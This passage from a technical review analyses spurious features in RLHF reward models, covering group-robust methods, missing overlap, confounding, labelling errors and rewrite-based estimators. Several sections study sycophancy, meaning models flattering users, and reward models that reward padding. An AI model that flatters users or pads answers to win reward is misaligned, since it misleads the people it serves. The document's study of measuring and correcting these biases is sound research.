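Most of the other results concern policies. The second stage of MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the trained policies with the starting model. On the first pair, the policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on a single reward model, with ten majority users per minority user, won 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points, but the minority's gain was also about ten points on the other two pairs. *MPO*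 (2025) notes that the method takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

A more basic problem is that the max-min rule compares reward levels across groups, but preference comparisons don't determine those levels. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards could therefore keep that group from ever counting as the worst off. Subtracting the starting policy's average reward from each group's rewards would remove this arbitrariness, but the scales still wouldn't be comparable, because a group with noisier annotators gets smaller reward gaps.

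Ramesh and colleagues' group robust preference optimization applies group DRO to DPO and to IPO, a related method with a squared loss. (They abbreviate it GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.) It updates the group weights essentially as Sagawa and colleagues do, with a correction for group size. In simulations with 300 comparisons and two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. Its advantage over weighting by group size was largest when the groups differed in both size and preferences.

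They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and another answer, chosen at random, as rejected. Compared with IPO, the robust version improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. It did so by giving more weight to two countries on which the model was already weak before preference training.

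Two aspects of this design limit what it implies about spurious features. The prompt names the country, so the policy can learn a different answer for each country, whereas a designer who wants invariance needs one reward that works for all groups. The most popular answer is also always marked as preferred, so the labels contain none of the annotator noise that makes group DRO favor hurried annotators. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

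Mandal and colleagues' policy results are mixed. With PPO and ρ = 0.1, scores on two unfamiliar test sets rose from 66.9 to 68.1 and from 59.9 to 61.6, but larger values of ρ mostly made little difference. With DPO, the score on familiar data rose steadily from 60.9 to 64.5 as ρ went from 0 to 1, the same range over which the reward models collapsed. It is unclear why, since a method that sacrifices performance on familiar data to protect against unfamiliar data should lower this score. The gain may come from concentrating on difficult examples and have little to do with robustness.

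Jian and Yang's experiments separate the effect of group weights from other kinds of robustness. They trained small models with DPO on synthetic preferences about emotional text, sorted the data into six groups by similarity and changed the group proportions at test time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-group accuracy was:

| Training method | Group proportions changed | Groups, prompts and preferences all changed |
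|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Group weights only | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| Prompt robustness only | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| All three components | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Group weights alone, which amount to Ramesh and colleagues' method, made almost no difference, even when only the group proportions changed. The same was true for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose worst-group accuracy under changed proportions was 83.4% with or without the weights. Most of the improvement on Qwen came from training on slightly altered versions of each prompt's internal representation. The groups here were clusters of similar text, which may have nothing to do with a feature that misleads the model. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains, but they had built their groups around a known spurious feature.

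## Missing overlap and unobserved confounding

A causal regularizer can work only if the data include examples that have the wanted features without the unwanted ones, or the reverse. This condition is called overlap. Such examples are rare in some preference datasets and absent from others. A related problem arises when the dataset doesn't record a confounder, such as annotators' expertise.

### Features that always occur together

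Suppose every accurate answer in a dataset is long and every inaccurate one is short. One reward gives 2.2 to accurate answers regardless of length, and another gives 2.2 to long answers regardless of accuracy. The two rewards are equal on every response in the data, so they have the same preference loss, the same distribution in every length bin, the same IRM slope in every environment and the same loss in every group. No penalty calculated from these rewards can favor one over the other, whatever its strength, and a marginal penalty on length would shrink both equally. Training will probably settle on whichever feature is easier for the network to learn, which is likely to be length.

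If the features nearly always coincide, a developer can separate them, but only with a lot of data. Let accuracy and length each differ by +1 or −1 within a pair, and let c be the correlation between the two differences. When reward gaps are small, the sampling variance of the estimated difference between the two features' rewards is proportional to

1 / (n(1 − c)),

where n is the number of comparisons. For the same precision, a correlation of 0.9 therefore requires ten times as many comparisons as no correlation, and 0.99 requires 100 times as many. The comparisons that separate the features are those between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. At c = 0.99, only 50 pairs in 10,000 are of this kind.

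Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general result. They define a dataset's *connectivity* as the smallest ratio, over any two candidate rewards, of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the responses that matter later. Their bound on the error in reward differences is proportional to 1/connectivity. For rewards that are linear in their features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the example, connectivity is therefore proportional to 1 − c if accuracy and length are unrelated in later use.

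They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions. Two datasets that emphasize safety, Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training data had lower connectivity than SHP, but its model reached 82.2%, which the researchers attribute to larger reward gaps. The results fit the theory reasonably well, though four datasets are too few to establish much.

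Overlap is hard to check in text because the full text of an answer determines its length, so overlap seems to fail in every dataset. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) shows that this failure is often only apparent. Both long and short texts just need to occur at every level of the content that could confound the comparison. The method trains a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without an attribute such as being long, and uses the two predictions as a summary of the confounding content. It then estimates the probability of the attribute given that summary. A probability close to 0 or 1 indicates a real violation.

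The method also shows why near-violations of overlap are a problem. If 99% of the answers with a given summary are long, each short one has to stand in for 99 long ones, so the estimate depends on a few annotators' choices. The method handles single texts with one outcome each, so a developer would need to adapt it to pairs. It also assumes that the text contains every common cause of the attribute and the outcome, but an annotator's expertise is not in the text.

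### Truthfulness and instruction following

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of limited overlap on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred and broke ties at random, so only ties added noise to the labels.

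They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. Each set had a different correlation between the two responses' gap in truthfulness and their gap in instruction following. The reward model was a small network on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B, and it received only the texts and labels, not the scores. One test set matched the training correlation. In the other, the more truthful response was always worse at following instructions, which produced a correlation of −0.8.

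| Training correlation | Approximate share of training pairs in which the two qualities conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from their formula for normally distributed score differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

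As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs but only 1.7 points on similar pairs. A developer who validates a reward model on data like the training set would therefore see little sign of the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so a model trained on it would probably resemble the one in the third row.

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, because an advantage on one quality partly cancels a disadvantage on the other. That probably explains much of the 4.8-point gap in the first row, so the decline down the last column is better evidence of the effect of overlap.

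Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as statistical, since no combination of features is strictly missing and unlimited data would identify both effects. That may be only part of the explanation, because if the network measures the two qualities imperfectly, a high correlation changes the best weights even with unlimited data. The experiment didn't vary the size of the training sets, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

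Neither quality is spurious in this experiment, so an invariance penalty would be the wrong remedy. Penalizing dependence on truthfulness, for example, would remove a quarter of the true reward and, because the two qualities are correlated, some of the rest.

### When annotators' goals match their prompts

Their other experiment concerns the confounder in Anthropic-HH, where the annotators' objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, always matches the prompt's subset. It tests whether a reward model can learn how someone focused on helpfulness would judge prompts in the harmlessness subset, and vice versa.

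To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar needed labels for combinations missing from the original data. They used a version of the dataset from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which adds synthetic labels so that every pair is judged on both objectives. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The sets varied in ρ, the share of comparisons in which the objective matched the prompt's subset, from 50% (equivalent to random assignment) to 100% (as in the original data).

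All the models received the annotator's objective, C, but not the prompt's subset. There were three architectures, each on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B:

- The *base* model adds C to the input of a single network.
- The *multihead* model first computes a representation of the prompt and response without using C, then passes it to one of two output networks, depending on C.
- The *adversarial* model is a multihead model with an extra network, the adversary, that tries to predict C from the representation.

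The adversarial model's training objective is

minimize over the reward model, maximize over the adversary: preference loss − λ · (adversary's prediction loss), with λ = 1.

The adversary learns to predict the objective, C, from the reward model's representation, while the reward model learns a representation that makes this difficult. C is meant to stand in for the type of prompt, so if the representation carries no information about C, the model can't base rewards on the type of prompt.

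The table shows accuracy on new comparisons in which the objective did not match the prompt, with accuracy on matching ones in parentheses:

| Share of matches in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% (60.9%) | 62.9% (66.0%) | 63.7% (66.3%) |
| 70% | 58.4% (62.5%) | 60.6% (67.2%) | 62.3% (67.6%) |
| 90% | 55.9% (64.2%) | 56.3% (67.9%) | 58.9% (68.4%) |
| 100% | 54.9% (64.1%) | 53.8% (67.9%) | 53.5% (68.4%) |

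When the objective and the prompt always matched in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched comparisons, and the adversarial model did worst. Its training data contained no harmlessness judgments on helpfulness prompts, and removing information from the representation can't supply them. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points and the base model only 1.0. The adversary therefore seems to make better use of limited overlap, but it still needs some.

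Part of the adversarial model's advantage may be unrelated to confounding. With random assignment, the text carries no information about C, so the adversary has nothing to remove. The adversarial model still beat the multihead model by 0.8 points on mismatched comparisons, perhaps because the extra term discourages overfitting. With 90% matches, the base model clearly overfit, ranking 73.7% of the mismatched training comparisons correctly but only 55.9% of new ones.

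### When nobody records the confounder

The dataset for these models recorded each annotator's objective, information that developers often lack. Without it, the multihead model can't select an output and the adversary has no target to predict.

Consider two groups of users. Experts prefer detailed answers by a reward gap of 2, and everyone else prefers plain ones by a gap of 1. Experts write 90% of the prompts on niche topics and 10% of the everyday prompts. If the dataset doesn't record who is an expert, a reward model with unlimited data learns the following:

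| Prompts | How often the detailed answer wins | Learned reward for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Niche, written by users | 82% | 1.5 |
| Everyday, written by users | 33% | −0.7 |
| Either kind, assigned at random to equal numbers of experts and others | 57% | 0.3 |

When users write their own prompts, the model attributes the difference to the topic. A non-expert who asks a niche question will get a detailed answer, even though non-experts prefer plain answers on every topic. The data would look the same if all users had the same tastes and preferred more detail on niche topics, so we cannot determine which explanation is correct by adding any penalty to the reward.

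Even if annotators' context is unrelated to the prompts, leaving it out changes what the reward model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward then ranks responses by their average probability of beating another response, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous preferences.

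Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect unrecorded context. Their models predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They then calculate r², the share of the total variation in reward that the text explains. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A low r² can warn of unrecorded context, but a high r² doesn't rule it out. If experts wrote every niche prompt, the choices on those prompts would all follow one taste and look consistent, so the check could miss confounding when it is most complete.

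*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies what a developer can learn about hidden types of annotators from one answer per person. If half of the annotators like a feature and the other half dislike it equally, every comparison between two responses splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared. Asking each person to choose among three responses distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the responses contain low, medium and high amounts of the feature, and each step up is worth +2 to one half and −2 to the other. Only 12% of people choose the medium response, compared with 33% if nobody cares. Under a linear reward model with known features and enough variety among the options, such choices identify the whole distribution of tastes.

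Asking the same person twice also helps, because repeated comparisons carry information about individual win probabilities (*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026). In the example, if the two responses differ by one step of the feature, people give the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if nobody cares about the feature. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful if people remember their first choice. The paper also notes that repeated comparisons from one user can be hard to obtain.

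Both approaches reveal differences in taste but don't remove confounding. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are randomly assigned and therefore unrelated to annotator type. That is reasonable for paid annotators who receive prompts from a queue, but not for users who write their own.

### Changing how the data are collected

*Randomized prompts* break the link between annotators and prompts. In the Anthropic-HH experiment, going from complete matching to random assignment raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons from 53.5% to 63.7% and lowered its accuracy on matching ones by about two points. Having 3,000 mismatched comparisons out of 30,000 was enough for about half of that gain, so a developer may not need to randomize everything.

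Randomizing prompts can send a specialist's question to someone without medical training, who may be unable to judge the answers. If the dataset still doesn't record expertise, the result is an average over experts and non-experts, like the 0.3 in the example, that describes neither group. Randomizing prompts also doesn't change correlations between features of the answers, such as length and completeness.

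Targeted edits can break those correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature and asking people to choose between them. They suggest focusing on cases where the model's uncertainty about which features matter is greatest.

Pairs that differ in only one feature are easier to interpret, but pairs in which two features conflict can do more to separate the features' effects. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.10. Replacing 10% of the pairs with pairs that differ in only one of the two features raises it to 0.14. Replacing them instead with pairs that set a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one raises it to 0.29.

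Pukdee and colleagues warn that edited pairs may not suit the Bradley–Terry model. The model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, but a chosen response made by editing the rejected one depends on it. The model can still fit any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 if each response appears in only one pair. Labeling the pairs by rule is a greater danger. If the improved version always wins, no finite reward gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

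Recorded annotator context makes it possible to estimate a separate reward for each type of annotator. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from demographics and past interactions. In their own experiment, however, models given every annotator's objective still failed when that objective always matched the prompt, because overlap has to hold within each type of annotator.

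Some relevant context is also unlikely to appear in a profile. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents it as a plausible and testable hypothesis that annotators' state while they work systematically shifts their choices. If the hypothesis is right, a developer would need to record working conditions as well as annotators' characteristics.

*Several environments* help if overlap is missing in one but present in another. If accurate answers are always long on one website but vary in length on a second, data from the second site can separate the effects of accuracy and length. Environments can also expose an unrecorded confounder. Suppose detail is worth +2 to experts and −1 to others, and experts write 90% of niche prompts on one site and 50% on another. The learned reward for detail on those prompts is then 1.5 on the first site and 0.3 on the second, so something other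 than the text must affect the choices. However, IRM would discard detail on niche prompts without recovering the separate values for experts and others.

### A guarantee based on learned representations

Ng and colleagues base the reward only on the non-spurious part of a text. They prove that a model can recover that part under certain conditions, with one theorem for datasets that record the spurious feature and another for datasets that don't.

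Both theorems describe a text by a set of hidden variables. If the dataset records the spurious feature, the assumptions are:

- The hidden variables generate the text, and the text determines them exactly.
- Some hidden variables are statistically independent of the spurious feature, and these count as non-spurious.
- The spurious feature has at least two values, and they produce different probabilities for any event that depends on the other hidden variables.

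With unlimited data, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and the spurious feature then recovers the non-spurious variables, up to a transformation that loses no information. The proof also requires every combination of hidden variables to be possible at every value of the spurious feature, which is a form of overlap. In a simulation that satisfied these assumptions, the true and recovered variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

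Preference data could fairly easily meet the requirement on the values of the spurious feature, but the definition of "non-spurious" is a serious obstacle. In the imaginary dataset where accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy is not independent of length, so the theorem classes accuracy as spurious. A model that satisfied the theorem perfectly would discard accuracy. The marginal penalty has the same drawback. The problem also affects the researchers' own sycophancy data, where the planted phrase accompanies correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Their method was more accurate in that experiment, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

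The shoe-review experiment also lacks overlap, because the training data contain no positive reviews about size. Training the reward model on all the hidden variables, instead of only the supposedly non-spurious ones, lowered worst-case accuracy from 60% to 55% and raised average concept bias from 0.15 to 0.42. Splitting the representation evidently reduced reliance on the concept, though the guarantee does not cover this dataset.

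The theorem for an unrecorded spurious feature uses differences between annotators instead. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. The aim is to recover the variables that all annotators use, and the theorem requires at least as many linearly independent sets of weights as there are hidden variables. These shared variables are the non-spurious ones if two further conditions hold:

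- Every annotator's reward depends on every non-spurious variable.
- No spurious variable affects every annotator's reward.

The first condition can easily fail in a large annotator pool, because a single annotator who ignores accuracy removes it from the shared variables. If each annotator independently has a 2% chance of ignoring accuracy, the probability that all 100 annotators use it is 13%. The theorem also assumes that the developer observes a noisy numerical reward from each annotator, but preference data contain only choices. Ng and colleagues tested only the method for a recorded feature.

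The second condition fails if all annotators like longer answers. Length is then one of the shared variables, and the method would keep it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone considers would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

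## Errors in measuring quality and the spurious feature

Even when overlap holds and the dataset records every confounder, a developer still works with flawed measurements. A classifier may mislabel the spurious feature, and random labeling errors weaken the regularizer's penalty. The reward model may misjudge quality and so reward length that doesn't make an answer better. A language model asked to change only an answer's length may change other things too, which distorts the tests meant to reveal the first two problems.

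### Random errors in labeling the feature

A program can count an answer's words exactly, but measuring flattery, jargon or vagueness requires judgment. *PersistBench* (2026) compared an automated judge of sycophancy with human labels on 50 responses, and the two agreed on 39. People also disagree with each other. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labeled 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, and pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time.

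Suppose half of all responses flatter the user, and a classifier mislabels each response at random with probability ε. The group it flags as flattering then contains a share ε of plain responses, and the other group contains a share ε of flattering ones. For the average of any function of the reward,

measured gap between the groups = (1 − 2ε) × true gap.

MMD is the largest difference between two groups' means over a class of functions. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, each difference is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so MMD is too, and squared MMD is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)². With 20% of labels wrong, 36% of the squared MMD remains.

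Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove a more general version for gaps in averages. Let α be the share of flagged responses that are really plain, and β the share of unflagged responses that really flatter. The factor is then 1 − α − β, which makes rare features much harder to penalize:

| Case | α | β | Squared MMD that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of responses flatter, 20% of labels wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 36% |
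| A tenth of responses flatter, 20% of labels wrong | 0.69 | 0.03 | 8% |
| The judge in *PersistBench* | 0.17 | 0.30 | 28% |

The last row follows from the judge's precision of 83% and recall of 81%, and assumes that its errors are otherwise random.

If the measured gap is exactly zero, the true gap is also zero, unless the labels carry no information at all. But training with a finite λ rarely brings the gap to zero. Suppose a given λ would halve the reward model's bonus for flattery if all the labels were correct. With 20% of the labels wrong, the same λ would leave 74% of the original bonus, assuming the preference loss and the penalty are both roughly quadratic in the bonus.

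A developer who knows the error rates can compensate by raising λ, here by a factor of 2.8. Lamy and colleagues do the equivalent for fairness constraints, tightening the permitted gap by the factor 1 − α − β, and they point to existing methods for estimating the error rates from noisy data. Their result also holds among records with the same label, so it covers the conditional penalty. However, a larger λ also magnifies the sampling noise in the MMD estimate, which labeling errors don't shrink.

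### Errors that depend on quality

All of this assumes that the classifier is equally likely to mislabel good and poor responses. Suppose instead that it detects only clumsy flattery. Take four equally common kinds of response: good and flattering, poor and flattering, good and plain, and poor and plain. The ideal reward gives 1 to good responses and 0 to poor ones. With correct labels, this reward would incur no penalty, because flattering and plain responses would have the same distribution of rewards.

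The classifier, however, flags only the poor flattering responses. Their average reward is 0, while the other three kinds average 0.67, so the marginal penalty now penalizes the ideal reward. The reward model can close this gap by adding a bonus of 1 for flattery, which raises both averages to 1. A penalty on whole distributions is harder to satisfy but also favors a bonus for flattery. With the Gaussian kernel from the earlier worked example, squared MMD falls from 0.35 with no bonus to 0.13 with a bonus of about 0.7. A penalty meant to remove flattery would therefore encourage it, and raising λ would make this worse.

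Some evidence suggests that real classifiers err in this direction. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested detectors on text from several language models. The best score was 88.1% on Mistral's responses but 65.0% on GPT's, and flattery was easier to detect in models that flattered more. If the models that flatter subtly also write better answers, labeling errors will depend on quality, but the study doesn't test that link directly.

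*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives a more reassuring result. Its method predicts people's group membership, and the fairness it achieved was close to what random errors would allow. I wouldn't rely on this result for flattery, which is a different kind of feature from group membership. A developer can check whether the classifier's errors depend on quality by having people label a sample of responses and comparing its error rates on good and poor ones.

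### Quality seen through noise

A reward model can learn to reward length even when the developer measures length perfectly and annotators don't care about it. The earlier table on how often a network correctly identifies accuracy showed this for a yes-or-no quality. When quality is continuous, the effect follows a simple formula.

Let quality Q and length Z each have variance 1, with correlation ρ. The network perceives quality only as Q̂ = Q + noise, where the noise has variance s² and is unrelated to quality and length. The best linear prediction of quality is aQ̂ + bZ, with weights that leave its errors uncorrelated with both inputs:

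a(1 + s²) + bρ = 1 and aρ + b = ρ.

Solving these gives

a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + s² − ρ²) and b = ρs²/(1 + s² − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.5, perceived quality gets a weight of 0.56 and length gets 0.26. Length has no effect on quality here, but it gets weight because the longer of two answers with the same perceived quality is probably better. The weight on length is zero when perceived quality has no noise and approaches ρ as the noise grows.

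*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* discusses the same problem in the social sciences. Researchers often conclude that a variable makes a "unique" contribution because it still predicts the outcome after they control for another. If they measured the control variable with error, the first variable may only be a proxy for what that measurement missed.

A marginal penalty overshoots in this example because better answers are longer, so it penalizes even the ideal reward, which has b = 0. If the variables are normally distributed, removing all dependence on length requires b = −aρ, or −0.34. Padding an answer by one standard deviation would then lower its reward by 0.34, although padding should make no difference. This may be one reason why length corrections often "overcorrect", a problem that *One Bias After Another* notes from earlier work.

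### Partialling length out

The May 2026 simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem and a proposed remedy. In it, user engagement raises both the quality and the length of an answer. Preference equals twice the quality plus noise, and the reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of quality. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so an adversary could gain reward by padding answers. The formula above gives 0.263 for ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.5, and doubling this to match the weight of quality in preference also gives about 0.53.

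The remedy is double machine learning, a method for estimating one variable's effect while adjusting for others. In the simulation, it works in three steps:

1. Predict preference from length, and predict perceived quality from length.
2. Subtract each prediction from the variable it predicts.
3. Regress what remains of preference on what remains of perceived quality.

The resulting reward gives length a weight of about zero, so padding gains nothing.

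That zero comes from the procedure more than from the data. In a linear model, these steps give perceived quality exactly the same weight as ordinary regression does, and the length term drops out, as it would even if annotators did like length. A designer who has already decided that length shouldn't count may be happy with this, but the result is not evidence that length had no effect on preference, which is an assumption of the simulation.

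A stronger assumption is that padding leaves perceived quality unchanged. The simulated reward model receives quality and length as two separate numbers, whereas a real one estimates quality from the text. If padding makes an answer look more thorough, removing a separate length term leaves that part of the bias in place. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that naive estimates of a textual feature's effect are badly biased, because the same text carries both the feature and the variables the analyst wants to hold fixed. Their correction first removes the part of those variables that the feature explains.

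### Rewriting twice

Testing a reward model on edited answers avoids the need to model quality, but the editor makes mistakes of its own. As explained earlier, Reber and colleagues deal with this by comparing a rewritten response with a second rewrite that reverses the change. They call the method RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) and test this double-rewrite estimate against two simpler ones:

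- The *naive* estimate subtracts the average reward of responses without the attribute from that of responses with it.
- The *single-rewrite* estimate compares each response with a version that a language model has rewritten to add or remove the attribute.

In one test, researchers checked whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

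The proof that this works in general relies on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect. If the reward is also bounded, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

If the first assumption fails for length, what remains is

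RATE estimate = true effect + (average reward from the side effects of lengthening − average reward from the side effects of shortening).

For example, if lengthening adds facts worth 0.3 and shortening removes facts worth 0.2, RATE overestimates the effect of length by 0.5. If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the attribute's effect in text written in the rewriter's style, which may differ from its effect in the original responses.

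### What RATE found

As the researchers added typos to a larger share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In a second test, they measured how much length affected a sentiment classifier. This effect should be near zero. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and did the reverse for negative reviews. The naive estimate changed a lot. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as the correlation grew.

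Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models of the time. Naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. One of the models was designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's measure, it had improved less on length than it first seemed, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

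I would treat the claim about length with some caution, because the first assumption is least secure for length. In one published example, an informal answer about video games scored 0.117, its longer rewrite 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with the single rewrite and 0.007 with the double rewrite. Most of the gain remained after shortening, so it probably came from tidier writing or added information.

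Some attributes also don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

### Later answers to imperfect rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their test pairs, then tried to correct the biases they found by training reward models on extra pairs in which the version with an exaggerated feature is always labeled as worse. This reduced disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% while maintaining overall performance on RewardBench. But these labels teach a model to penalize the feature, whereas invariance only requires the model to ignore it. Labeling the pairs as ties would be closer to the definition of invariance.

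Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What*, argue that an edit's effect means little without a baseline. In 919 medical questions, a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. When they reanalyzed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, but the method still detected gender bias in guessing occupations from biographies.

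This criticism applies most to measures that ignore the direction of a change, such as how often an answer changes or the mean squared difference in reward between two versions. Random sensitivity to wording inflates those measures, but it tends to average out in a signed estimate like RATE's.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests each proposed explanation of a reward in both directions. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's reward. For one reward model, 65% of the best explainer's proposals passed the first test, but only 48% passed both. A rewriter that improves every response it edits could make a false explanation pass the first test, but it would make the second harder to pass.

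Two other methods treat changes that many rewrites share in opposite ways. The first, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses rewrites to learn which directions in a reward model's internal representation correspond to attributes such as length, and then reduces the reward's dependence on them. A separate "artifact term" in training absorbs changes common to the rewrites, so that the direction learned for length, for example, doesn't also capture general tidying. Across five reward models, average accuracy on a hard benchmark of stylistic biases rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 54.5% after fine-tuning on rewritten pairs. That comparison doesn't show how much the artifact term contributed.

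*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) combines scores from panels of AI judges and gives less weight to scoring patterns that change when a rewrite alters only style. The method keeps shifts common to all the rewrites because a consistent shift can itself be a bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. This makes sense when a program swaps two answers verbatim, but if a rewriter also fixes typos, the method could treat the judges' legitimate dislike of errors as a bias. The paper's error bound reflects this risk, since the estimate is accurate only if rewriting errors and sampling noise are small compared with the judges' real sensitivity to style. The method still beat existing ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets.

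*DynaCF* (2026) creates edited responses with rules for each domain instead of free-form rewriting by a language model. Rules make fewer unintended changes, but they can't produce a valid edit for every comparison. Comparisons without one keep their original weight in training.

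## Choosing the strength of the penalty without shifted test data

Every invariance penalty needs a strength, λ, which developers usually choose by trying several values and keeping the model that does best on held-out comparisons. When those comparisons come from the training source, they tend to favor λ = 0, because the spurious feature predicts the label there too. The penalty's benefit appears only in data where the feature's association with the label has changed, and developers rarely have such data. Some of it can't exist yet, because it would include responses that the finished policy hasn't written.

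Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in 70% of training pairs, as in the imaginary dataset, but in only 30% of pairs after deployment. The table compares the reward that ordinary training would learn from unlimited data with the best reward that ignores length:

| How often the network reads accuracy correctly | Reward | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, new setting | Loss, same source | Loss, new setting |
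|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary | 66% | 34% | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 60% | Ignores length | 58% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 75% | Ordinary | 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 75% | Ignores length | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the weaker network, a developer who validates on the same source would choose λ = 0 to gain 8 points of accuracy, and would lose 24 points after deployment. With the better network, length never outweighs the network's estimate of a response's accuracy, so both rewards rank every pair the same way and validation accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The loss does differ, and on the same source it is lower at λ = 0.

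This conflict is general. In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can't minimize both its prediction error and the discrepancy between data sources at once. They point out that most methods nevertheless select models by prediction error alone, and propose using both. Even Veitch and colleagues, who trained models at many penalty strengths, used validation loss to decide when to stop each training run.

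### What the published sweeps can justify

In their sycophancy experiment, Wang and colleagues tried λ = 0 and seven values from 0.1 to 10. In the length experiment, they tried five values of λ from 0.1 to 100 and combined each with three bin counts (10, 20 and 30) and four strengths of the KL term, which made 60 policies. The 56 baseline policies combined the same four KL strengths with two learning rates and seven settings of an explicit deduction for length.

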